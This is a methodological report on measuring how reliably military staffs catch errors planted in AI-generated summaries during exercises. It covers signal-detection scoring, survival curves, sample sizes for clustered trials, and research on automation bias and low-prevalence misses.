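Suppose a staff reads 120 statements, of which 24 are plants and 96 are clean. It marks 15 of the plants and 6 of the clean statements as errors. Its catch rate is 62.5 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 6.25 per cent.

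The theory assumes that each statement arouses some level of suspicion. The levels for clean items form a bell curve, and the levels for plants form another of the same width, usually further up the scale. The staff marks any statement whose level is above a certain threshold. An analyst can use the rates at which the staff marks plants and clean items to work out how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies.

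The calculation first turns each rate into a z-score. This is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has the given share of the curve below it. A rate of 62.5 per cent gives a z-score of about 0.32, and 6.25 per cent gives about −1.53. Then:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.32 − (−1.53) ≈ 1.85
- Bias: c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.32 − 1.53) ≈ 0.61

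Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. At zero, the staff can't tell plants from clean items. At 1.85, the staff can tell them apart fairly well, but the curves still overlap, so it can't catch every plant without also flagging some true statements.

Bias is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive value means the staff is reluctant to mark items. With the same sensitivity and a threshold at the midpoint, this staff would catch about 82 per cent of the plants and wrongly mark about 18 per cent of the clean items. It would catch five more plants but raise eleven more false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a missed error could do and how long a false alarm takes to settle.

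A staff that marks 90 per cent of the plants and 90 per cent of the clean items has a catch rate well above 62.5 per cent. But its sensitivity is zero because it marks both at the same rate, and its bias is −1.28 because it marks almost everything. The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so analysts adjust the counts slightly in those cases.

If analysts count sending a plant for checking as a catch, they also need to count how often the staff sends clean items for checking. Otherwise, a staff that checks everything would seem more discerning than it is. But checking a clean item isn't a false alarm, since a careful officer may well confirm a true bridge limit before sending tanks across. The simplest solution is to calculate sensitivity only from statements that the staff explicitly marks as wrong.

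This method doesn't suit omissions well, because nobody can mark a missing sentence about an air-defence launcher and there is no obvious clean item to compare it with. That is another reason to score omissions separately. The method also treats a staff as one reader with one threshold, but a cautious engineer and a trusting planner may have very different thresholds, and pooling their marks blurs the result. With only 24 plants, both numbers also have a wide margin of error.

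### How long did the error last?

Time to catch runs from when a planted output first appears in front of a staff member. If a summary arrives at 0600 and nobody opens it until 0630, this measure excludes the half-hour delay, so it helps to record the delivery time too.

Suppose ten planted false outputs appear at the same time, 40 minutes before the staff releases an order. Officers catch five of them, after 4, 7, 12, 20 and 35 minutes. The other five are still in the order when it goes out.

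The median time among the catches is 12 minutes, but this figure excludes the five plants the staff missed, which lasted longest. Counting all ten, the staff took 35 minutes to catch half of them. If it had also missed the plant it caught at 35 minutes, the median among the catches would have fallen to 9.5 minutes, even though the staff had done worse. We would know only that the median for all ten was longer than 40 minutes.

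A survival curve avoids this problem by showing the share of plants still uncaught over time. Medical researchers use such curves to show how many patients are still alive after a treatment. Here the curve starts at 100 per cent and drops to 90 per cent at 4 minutes, 80 at 7, 70 at 12, 60 at 20 and 50 at 35, where it stays until release. The area under the curve is the average time a plant stood uncaught, which was 27.8 of the 40 minutes.

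Analysts have to decide how to count the five plants that the staff had not caught when it released the order at minute 40. They can treat release as the end of observation, which statisticians call censoring. The staff might have caught another plant at minute 41, so analysts know only that each of the five lasted at least 40 minutes. Analysts can also treat release as failure, because the false statement is now in an order that other people will follow.

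The difference matters when plants appear at different times. If ten more appear only ten minutes before release, and the staff catches two of them, after 4 and 7 minutes, it has caught 7 of 20 plants, or 35 per cent, and 13 false statements go out with the order. But the staff was no slower with the late plants, because it caught two from each group of ten within ten minutes of their appearing.

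Kaplan–Meier, the usual method for drawing a survival curve, accounts for this. It divides the number of catches at each delay by the number of plants still under observation after that delay. All 20 are under observation at 4 minutes, but only eight are at 12 minutes, because the late plants have dropped out. The curve is identical to the earlier one, reaching 50 per cent at 35 minutes.

The censored curve shows how fast the staff finds errors, and the failure count shows how many got through. A commander about to issue the order needs the failure count, while someone deciding how much time to allow for checking would learn more from the curve. But the curve relies on the assumption that the staff would have caught the late plants at the same pace if it had had longer, and officers rushing to finish an order may have stopped checking altogether.

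Censoring can also mislead if the staff chooses when to release the order. A staff that has just found several errors may hold the order back to look for more, while one that suspects nothing may send it early. Exercise control can avoid this by fixing the release time. Accidental deletions cause a related problem, because the staff can no longer catch a planted error once the text is gone. Analysts can account for this by showing, for each point in time, the shares of plants that had been caught, deleted by accident or left in place.

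### The cost of checking

Two staffs with the same catch rate may have spent very different amounts of time to achieve it. One measure of that time is staff minutes, the total time officers spend on checks. Another is delay, which is how much later a decision or order comes out. If three officers each spend ten minutes checking the bridge limit at the same time, they use 30 staff minutes but delay the order by ten minutes at most.

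Suppose each statement marked as wrong takes six staff minutes to settle. The staff that marked 15 plants and 6 clean items would spend 126 minutes on them, or about 8 for each plant it caught. But one statement in five was a plant, and real model output may contain far fewer errors. If one statement in 100 were wrong and the staff marked plants and clean items at the same rates as before, 1,000 statements would lead to about 6 catches and 62 false alarms. Settling them all would take nearly seven hours, or about 65 staff minutes for each error caught. The same false-alarm rate could therefore take up much more staff time per error caught in daily work than in an exercise with many plants.

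This arithmetic leaves out checks that end without a mark, which may well take most of the time. Logs can show how long officers kept source documents open, but not whether anyone was reading them. Observers could also note at regular intervals what each officer is doing. Comparing sessions with and without plants would show how much work the planted errors added, and sessions without AI would show whether checking uses up the time the tool saves.

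Delay is harder to measure if exercise control fixes the release time. The order then goes out at 1800 however long the staff spends checking, and the checking takes time from other work, perhaps leaving a fuel plan unfinished. If the staff can choose when to release the order, the delay is visible, but how much it matters depends on the operation. An extra hour may do no harm if the brigade crosses at Orre the following night, but it could be serious if the troops need the last daylight to reach the river.

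## How many planted errors are needed?

An exercise with only a few planted errors gives only a rough idea of how well a staff catches them. Suppose exercise control plants 20 errors and the staff catches 12, or 60 per cent. The commander wants to know what share of similar errors the staff would catch next month, and that could easily be 45 or 75 per cent.

### Twelve catches out of 20

A confidence interval shows how far luck could have moved the result. If analysts calculated a 95 per cent interval after each of many tests, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true catch rate.

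The formula in most textbooks works badly for small tests. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that with 40 trials and a true rate of 50 per cent, its "95 per cent" interval contains the true rate only 92 per cent of the time. If a staff catches all 20 plants, the textbook interval runs from 100 per cent to 100 per cent, as if the staff could never miss anything. For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a very similar alternative. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the Wilson formula, which for a 95 per cent interval is:

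- Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96, because 95 per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. If a staff catches 12 of 20 planted errors (p = 0.6, n = 20), the interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent, so the staff may miss most errors or catch nearly four in five.

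A staff that catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of nearly 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. This is because a staff that misses 14 per cent of errors has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86 to the power of 20). To show with the same confidence that its miss rate is below 5 per cent, a staff would have to catch 59 planted errors without a miss.

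### Five plants in the same headquarters

These calculations treat every plant as an independent test, but results from the same headquarters are related. The same tired engineer may read three of the plants, and a chief of staff who insists on seeing sources makes all of them more likely to be caught. If the 20 plants were split among four staffs, five each, they would provide less information than if each went to a different staff.

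Statisticians call such groups clusters and measure the loss with the design effect, which Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, use to plan medical trials:

- Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of plants per staff, and ρ, the within-staff correlation, measures how alike the results for one staff's plants are. It is 0 if results from the same staff are no more alike than results from different staffs, and 1 if each staff catches either all its plants or none. With five plants per staff and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. Dividing the 20 plants by 1.8 gives an effective sample of about 11, which widens the interval to about 32 to 82 per cent.

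The 0.2 is a guess, since nobody appears to have measured this correlation for staffs checking AI outputs. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations in education lie between 0 and 0.2, though the full range is very wide. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because four staffs are too few to show how much staffs differ.

Giving every staff the same five planted errors makes the comparison between staffs fair, but the result then depends on those five errors, however many staffs take part, and a sixth might be much harder to catch. In tests of AI models, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions, and the two need different estimates of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical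 models that also estimate how difficult each question is. The same approach could distinguish hard plants from weak staffs if there were enough plants and staffs.

### Telling 50 per cent from 70 per cent

Comparing two groups takes many more plants than most people would expect. Suppose an army wants to know whether a checklist raises the catch rate from 50 to 70 per cent. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula:

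- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of plants in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two true catch rates. The 1.96 allows a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the army needs 91 plants in each group.

With only 20 plants per group, the army would have about a one in four chance of detecting the true improvement of 20 percentage points. Any statistically significant improvement it did find would be exaggerated, because in a test that small the observed gap has to reach about 30 points before analysts can rule out luck by the usual standard.

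Clustering further raises the number of planted errors needed. Multiplying 91 by the design effect of 1.8 gives about 164 planted errors per group, or 33 staffs with five each. The army would need 66 staffs in total, or 44 if the within-staff correlation were 0.05 instead of 0.2.

Adding plants to each exercise seems an obvious way to manage with fewer staffs, but it soon stops helping. Hemming and colleagues show that the number of clusters in each group has to exceed n × ρ, which here is 91 × 0.2, or 18.2. Their formulas give these requirements for the checklist trial:

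| Staffs in each group | Plants per staff | Plants in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 5 | 165 |
| 25 | 11 | 275 |
| 20 | 41 | 820 |
| 19 | 91 | 1,729 |
| 18 or fewer | No number is enough | – |

Increasing the planted errors per staff from 5 to 11 reduces the number of staffs needed in each group by eight, which may be worthwhile. Increasing them from 41 to 91 reduces it by only one, and the AI output would then contain so many errors that officers would stop using it.

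An army that goes ahead with only a few staffs also has to choose its analysis carefully. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* (Kahan, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) simulated trials of a treatment that did nothing. With six clusters, one common method found an effect in 18.5 per cent of the trials, instead of the intended 5 per cent. The paper also reanalysed a real trial of two blood transfusion policies across six clusters of patients. Methods unsuited to so few clusters gave strong evidence of a difference, while suitable methods gave borderline evidence at best. A simple remedy is to calculate one catch rate for each staff and compare those rates, although this can make a real difference harder to detect.

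Recording how long a staff takes to catch each plant can reduce the number of plants needed, because a catch rate counts a catch after five minutes the same as one after fifty. Freeman and Lillard (2012), in *Continuous Metrics for Efficient and Effective Testing*, give the example of a chemical agent detector that has to raise the alarm within a minute. Testers would need 224 trials if they recorded only whether it did so, but 80 if they recorded how long it took. The reduction would probably be smaller in a staff test, because a plant that nobody catches has no catch time, and Freeman and Lillard list such non-detections among the difficulties of their approach.

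### Why one exercise can't rank officers

The airport screeners needed about 100 fakes each to reach a reliability of 0.7, far more than an officer would see in one exercise. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

- r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

Here r₁ is the known reliability, r₂ is the predicted reliability, and k is the length of the new test divided by the length of the old one. If a test of 100 trials has a reliability of 0.7, then k is 0.1 for a test of ten trials, and its predicted reliability is 0.07 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.19.

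At a reliability of 0.19, luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in officers' scores. If two officers get different scores on ten plants, and ability and luck both follow bell curves, the higher scorer would have the greater ability only about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. At the airport, reaching the 0.8 recommended for scores with consequences took between 159 and 324 fakes per screener, depending on the half-year.

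For X-ray screeners, the formula's predictions closely matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues had measured on as few as five fakes. Applying it to officers means assuming that plants in a headquarters behave like X-ray trials, and they may not. The formula requires that every trial measure the same skill and that luck on one trial be independent of luck on the next. A false bridge limit and a false interrogation report call for different knowledge, and an officer who catches one plant may start looking for others. Officers may also differ from each other more than screeners, who all have similar training, and larger differences would make the scores more reliable. The 0.19 is therefore only an illustration, but the true figure would have to be several times higher to justify a ranking.

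### Estimating the errors nobody planted

Plants can also help estimate how many of the model's own errors the staff missed. The method comes from software testing, where engineers call it error seeding. Around 1970 Gerald Weinberg, who wrote about the psychology of programming, suggested adding random errors to programs to train and assess the people testing them. Weinberg borrowed the idea from an American air-defence system that kept radar operators alert by showing them artificial aircraft. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM turned it into a way to estimate how many real errors a program contains. A survey of software testing by the US National Bureau of Standards gives Mills's formula:

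- E = I × S ÷ K

In a headquarters, E would be the estimated number of organic errors, I the number of organic errors the staff found, S the number of plants, and K the number of plants found. Suppose the staff finds 12 of 20 plants and 9 organic errors. The estimate is then 9 × 20 ÷ 12, or 15 organic errors, of which six are still hidden. A staff that found 60 per cent of the plants probably also found 60 per cent of the organic errors, and 9 is 60 per cent of 15.

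The uncertainty in the catch rate carries over to this estimate. If the true rate could be between 39 and 78 per cent, the total could be between about 12 and 23, which would leave 3 to 14 errors undetected. The count of nine organic errors found also depended partly on chance, which widens the range further.

The estimate is wrong if plants are easier or harder to find than organic errors. If the staff catches 60 per cent of plants but only 30 per cent of organic errors, the nine organic errors it found came from about 30, and 21 are still hidden. If it catches 90 per cent of organic errors, only one is still hidden. Planners can't tell from the scores which is true. At the airport, screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items used in covert tests. If the same happened in a headquarters, the formula would make the AI output look more accurate than it was.

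According to the survey, randomly choosing which lines to alter can make seeded errors more realistic. Designers could choose sentences from a summary in the same way, instead of picking the ones easiest to falsify. Experts also have to confirm that the organic errors the staff found really are errors. If three of the nine turn out to be true statements, the estimate drops from 15 to 10.

Even a staff that finds every plant can't be sure that it has found every organic error. Suppose it finds all 20 plants and nine organic errors. If there was a tenth organic error, the text contained 30 errors and the staff missed one. If plants and organic errors are equally easy to find, the chance that the missed error would be organic rather than a plant is 10 in 30. Mills's method therefore gives only 67 per cent confidence that the staff found every organic error.

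### What a larger test would cost

The most realistic way to get enough planted errors is to pool results from many exercises. Each commander gives up a little training time for five planted errors, and the staffs work as they normally do. All the exercises would have to use the same scoring rules and errors of similar difficulty. The main drawbacks are expense and time. At the price of the Pentagon's cyber assessments, the 66 tests in the checklist trial would cost between $26 million and $53 million. If an army has ten suitable exercises a year, the trial would take nearly seven years, and the AI tool would change several times in that period. An army that only wants to estimate its catch rate to within 10 percentage points needs about 96 planted errors before adjusting for clustering within staffs. The adjustment raises that to 173, which requires 35 staffs.

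Short vignettes are much faster. In a vignette, a small team might get one AI summary, a folder of source reports and half an hour to make a decision. If half the vignettes contain a planted error, a team that works through ten of them in five hours sees five plants. A staff college with about 260 students could form 66 teams of four and finish the checklist trial in a day. The designers would have to write and check ten small scenarios, but the bigger drawback is that vignettes are less realistic. Four people with one summary don't have the handovers and competing work that let errors through in a headquarters, and they may grow suspicious once they have found an error or two. Ranking individuals would also be impractical, because an officer working alone at that pace would need 20 days to see 100 plants.

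An army can also test each staff under both conditions, for example with and without software that links every claim in a summary to its source. The differences between staffs then largely cancel out. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, give the design effect for this kind of trial:

- Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ − m × η

The new symbol, η, is the correlation between plants that the same staff sees in different sessions. It is usually lower than ρ because staffs change between sessions, and one rule of thumb sets it at 0.8 times ρ. With five plants per session, ρ = 0.2 and η = 0.16, the design effect falls from 1.8 to 1. The army would need about 20 staffs instead of 66. Another rule of thumb sets η at half of ρ, in which case the army would need about 26 staffs.

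Each staff has to attend two sessions, and the designers need two scenarios with different plants. Half the staffs should start with the software and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. With so few staffs, the analysis also needs the care that Kahan and colleagues describe. According to *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, the usual corrections for trials with fewer than about 30 clusters reduce power, so the army should recruit a few more staffs than the formula gives.

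This design works better for testing software than for testing a checklist or a training course, because a staff can switch off software for the second session but can't forget what it has learned. If the staffs that start with the checklist keep using its questions from memory, the exercise will understate the checklist's effect, and the army would be better off using separate groups for the two conditions.

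## Do staffs check in an exercise as they would in operations?

A large enough test can show how many planted errors staffs catch during exercises. Their catch rate in operations may differ substantially, and nobody appears to have measured both in the same headquarters. Indirect evidence comes from experiments with airport screeners, students, pilots and doctors. Most of these suggest that staffs catch more in an exercise, because a test tends to contain more errors than daily work and officers are more likely to expect them. But the lack of real consequences could lower the catch rate in an exercise.

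### People miss what they rarely see

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues gave people a simulated baggage-screening task. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

Professional training doesn't remove the tendency to miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues later had newly trained airport screeners search five sets of X-rays for guns, knives and bombs, which were rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on the fourth set and kept some of that improvement when weapons became rare again in the fifth. A staff that encounters a dozen planted errors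 on Monday may likewise check more carefully on Tuesday. Designers who want to test both low and high frequencies of planted errors should therefore start with the low one.

How often each kind of error appears may matter, as well as the total number of errors. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security. Players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had had less practice at recognising the rare items, which could explain part of the gap. If officers behave similarly, a week of planted wrong numbers will keep them alert to wrong numbers but not to false attributions.

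A rough calculation shows how much this could inflate a catch rate. Suppose rarity raises people's threshold for objecting but doesn't change how well they can tell a target from a harmless item. In the signal-detection model, a rise in misses from 7 to 30 per cent then means the threshold rose by 1.476 − 0.524, or about 0.95 standard deviations. The staff in the earlier example caught 62.5 per cent of its plants when one statement in five was false. If its threshold rose by the same amount, it would catch about 26 per cent. The true drop would probably be smaller, because the frequency of Wolfe's targets fell from one in two to one in 100, while that of the staff's false statements would fall only from one in five.

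Whether any of this carries over to reading depends on why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that observers sometimes get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" button and press it too soon. A staff officer has no such button, so that part of the effect shouldn't carry over. Other explanations could apply to an officer reading the ninth accurate summary of the night. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* mentions that people may demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, and may stop looking earlier. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people disengage from the task.

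Planting errors might also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* treats adding targets as a way to reduce those misses. A planted error is an added target, so it could make a staff more alert. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, and only one raised the detection of rare targets. That attempt used bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. A few scattered plants that nobody reveals until the end probably change a staff's behaviour much less than such bursts would.

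### A tool that is usually right

People also watch a machine less closely once it has behaved the same way for a while. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three jobs at once on a flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred, balanced the fuel tanks, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges for faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The computer missed two at its high setting and seven at its low setting, which the participants had to spot themselves. The setting stayed constant for one group and alternated every ten minutes for the other.

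Both groups knew that the computer was not completely reliable. In the first ten minutes, they did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's missed faults they noticed. In every later block, the group whose computer varied in reliability noticed more of them. Its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate for the group whose computer had constant reliability stayed much lower. Near the end, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring, and the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up. Parasuraman and colleagues call the problem complacency, and think that people form a fixed view of a machine early and stop questioning it.

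Participants whose computer's reliability stayed constant did no better when it missed seven faults per ten-minute block than when it missed two. This is only weak evidence against the low-prevalence effect. Splitting 24 people four ways leaves about six in each subgroup, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and two missed faults every ten minutes is not rare.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people, who detected a computer's failures very efficiently when supervising it was their only job. Whether the computer's reliability was constant mattered only when they had other tasks too. A test that gives officers only a summary to check could therefore make them look far more vigilant than they are in a busy headquarters.

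A review quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) likewise found that people made more mistakes with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Officers trying a new AI tool in a five-day exercise may still be deciding how much to trust it, while a staff that has used it every day for six months has probably long since decided. If so, the exercise would overstate how well a staff that uses the tool daily checks its outputs, and the overstatement would grow as the tool became more accurate.

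Planted errors in an AI summary most closely resemble the false cues in experiments by Linda Skitka, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation for NASA. In one experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, 80 students responded to 100 events on a flight simulator. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

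The aid also gave six false cues, such as recommending action on a gauge that was reading normally. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, although they knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, and could check it by glancing at another part of the screen. Still, students with the aid got about 89 of the 100 events right, compared with about 84 for students without it.

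### Doctors and cadets

Reading gauges and X-rays is very different from checking paragraphs of text. The closest experiment with language-model drafts is by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which the average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty messages. The PcMED Project reports that 20 primary care doctors in a simulation worked through 18 drafts, four of which contained errors, and that only one doctor dealt with all four. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 90 per cent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

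The doctors missed most of the errors even though more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. They might miss more in a real inbox, where faulty drafts are presumably rarer. But they may also have checked less carefully in the study because they knew that no patient was waiting for the reply. The study used only four errors, so a different set could have given a very different result. It appeared in May 2025, and the model that wrote the drafts is now old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, and the search experiments suggest that people would then miss a larger share of those that remain.

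People catch far more errors when they already know what the text should contain. *For the record*, the review of clinical note-taking software, reports that doctors' review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Speech-recognition errors are often easy to see, and a doctor can correct a note from memory. A planner reading about a bridge usually can't do the same, having never been there.

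The closest experiment with military participants tested responses to an algorithm's advice rather than to errors in a model's text. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They were less prone to over-rely on the algorithm than 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task.

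The comparison suggests that experiments with students may make officers look worse than they are. But the public took the survey earlier, when people had less experience of AI, and only 45 per cent of the invited cadets completed it. Those cadets took a median of 12 minutes and weren't running a headquarters at the same time. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found both problems in experts as well as novices.

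### How much does a warning help?

Officers in an exercise may suspect that someone is testing them, so it matters how much suspicion improves checking. Skitka's second experiment offers the best comparison. Its 144 students all knew that the automated aid could be wrong. Some were told that they could check its advice, and others were told that they had to. A third group was also told that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and learned what kinds of mistakes to expect.

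| Briefing | False cues followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and here is how people over-rely on it | 2.59 |

Only the third group did significantly better, rejecting 57 per cent of the false cues compared with 36 per cent in the first group. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages made no measurable difference. None of the briefings helped students notice events that the aid had failed to announce, which are the experiment's closest equivalent to an omission in an AI summary.

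The review of complacency and bias is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent people from over-relying on automation. Skitka's result is compatible with this, since even the best-briefed students followed more than 40% of the false cues.

A standard reminder to check AI output therefore probably wouldn't inflate an exercise's catch rate much. A lecture on over-reliance the same morning could raise it by about 20 percentage points, so organisers should give that lecture only if staffs also get it before operations. Telling officers that somebody has planted errors may have a stronger effect. Skitka didn't test such a warning, and the hospital trial that primed staff before a phishing attack was too imprecise to settle the question.

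Officers may also check differently depending on whether they have experienced false outputs or only been told about them. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that people search differently depending on whether they learned how common targets are from experience or from instructions. Catching a planted output gives officers this kind of experience, so analysts should report results for the first plant in each exercise separately from those for later ones.

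### Do two people catch more than one?

A second person often improves checking much less than expected. In the same experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. One member of each pair flew the simulator and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the screen while doing two-digit multiplications, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six false cues, and the pairs did not do significantly better than the individuals. Skitka et al. (2000) later published the comparison in *Automation bias and errors*.

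If the second student had checked independently and as well as the first, pairs should have done much better. Students working alone followed about 54 per cent of the false cues, so both members of a pair would have missed the same cue only 29 per cent of the time (0.54 × 0.54). A pair that rejected a cue whenever either member objected would therefore have followed fewer than two of the six. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size. Pilots flying in pairs at NASA also kept making such errors, though that study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

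Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each faulty draft, so a randomly chosen doctor would catch a given error 25 to 35 per cent of the time. If three randomly chosen doctors each edited the draft without seeing the others' work, at least one would catch the error 60 to 75 per cent of the time.

A headquarters mixes both arrangements. An intelligence officer and an engineer may read the same summary in separate tents, while two planners share a copy at one desk. Skitka also describes earlier research in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as people working alone. A test that gives every officer a private copy to mark up would therefore overstate how well a staff catches errors when its members share a copy.

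### Nobody gets hurt in an exercise

Nobody dies when a simulated brigade sends its tanks over the wrong bridge, so officers may check less carefully in an exercise than in operations. The catch rate measured in the exercise would then be too low. But officers may also check more carefully than usual because a general is visiting or an observer is taking notes.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people got faster and more accurate at finding rare targets when some targets earned larger rewards than others. When reward and frequency worked against each other, frequency had the stronger effect. But the rewards in this laboratory study were only a few points, so it doesn't show that frequency would still have the stronger effect in a war, where lives are at stake.

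Holding people accountable doesn't necessarily make them check more. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them answerable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Exercise control can announce that the scores will go to the commander, but it can't easily produce the sense of responsibility that an officer feels when a real convoy is on the road.

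Being observed could make staffs check more or less than they would in operations. Skitka summarises a theory that the presence of other people strengthens whatever a person is already inclined to do. An engineer who habitually opens the source report might do so more often under observation, while a planner who habitually trusts the summary might accept it even faster. No one appears to have measured this effect in staffs working with AI text.

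### Deadlines and quiet nights

Time pressure probably reduces checking, though the evidence is indirect. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Effort matters most to people short of time. Doctors in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*. At that pace, an officer with 20 summaries a day would need an hour and a half to edit them.

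Stress can also lead people to reject correct output. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. An exercise calmer than the real operation could therefore understate how often staffs reject correct output, as well as how often they miss errors.

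More time doesn't fully solve the problem either. Forcing people to respond more slowly was one of the six attempts that failed to improve detection of rare targets. Operations also include long quiet periods, when people's minds may wander, while exercise organisers tend to fill every hour with events. A busy five-day exercise may be more demanding than a slow week in a real headquarters but much easier than the first night of a war, so designers have to decide which of those two situations to imitate.

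### What realism costs

The simplest way to make an exercise more realistic is to plant fewer errors. Suppose a staff reads 120 AI-written statements a day for five days, or 600 in all. The table shows how many staffs an army would need to estimate the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. It uses the earlier formula and the earlier guess of 0.2 for the within-staff correlation.

| Share of statements with a plant | Plants per staff | Staffs needed |
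|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 120 | 20 |
| 1 in 20 | 30 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 in 300 | 2 | 58 |
| 1 in 600 | 1 | 96 |

Cutting the number of plants from 120 per staff to six makes the exercise more realistic and raises the number of staffs needed only from 20 to 32, since extra plants in the same staff add little information. If the correlation between results within a staff were lower, at 0.05, the same cut would raise the number needed more, from 6 to 20. Below one plant in 100 outputs, the number of staffs needed rises steeply at either correlation.

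The model's own errors also count towards the error frequency. If it fabricated as often as the clinical model that Asgari and colleagues tested, 600 sentences would contain about nine fabrications before designers planted any. Planting six more would bring the total to about 15, or about one sentence in 40. With text prepared in advance, designers can keep the total the same by correcting one of the model's own errors for each error they plant.

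A long run of correct output before the first planted error gives officers time to settle into their usual habits. Leaving the first day free of planted errors would cut the number per staff from six to about five and raise the number of staffs needed from 32 to 35. An army that wants to know only how staffs respond to the first error gets one result from each staff, so it would need 96 staffs. One day may be too short for habits to form. Using staffs that already work with the tool every day is probably better than trying to create habits during the exercise, because they would bring their own.

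The main drawback of giving teams a normal workload is the extra time it takes. In the short vignettes described earlier, a team only studied one summary and made a decision. Adding radio calls, briefings and a second planning problem might double the length of each vignette, so a team would see two or three plants instead of five in a five-hour period. The checklist trial would then need about 96 teams instead of 66. Given how well people supervised the computer when they had no other job, the extra teams are probably worth the expense.

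Organisers could also give general notice without saying when the plants will come. For example, a command could tell its staffs that some AI outputs in the next six months may contain planted errors, and then plant errors in only half of the exercises. To test 32 staffs with one plant per 100 statements, it would need 64 exercises under that notice. The 32 exercises without plants would show how often staffs check and raise false alarms when nothing is planted. Measuring how much the notice changes the catch rate would take a separate comparison. If the notice had as large an effect as Skitka's best briefing, detecting it would take about 66 staffs, as in the checklist trial.

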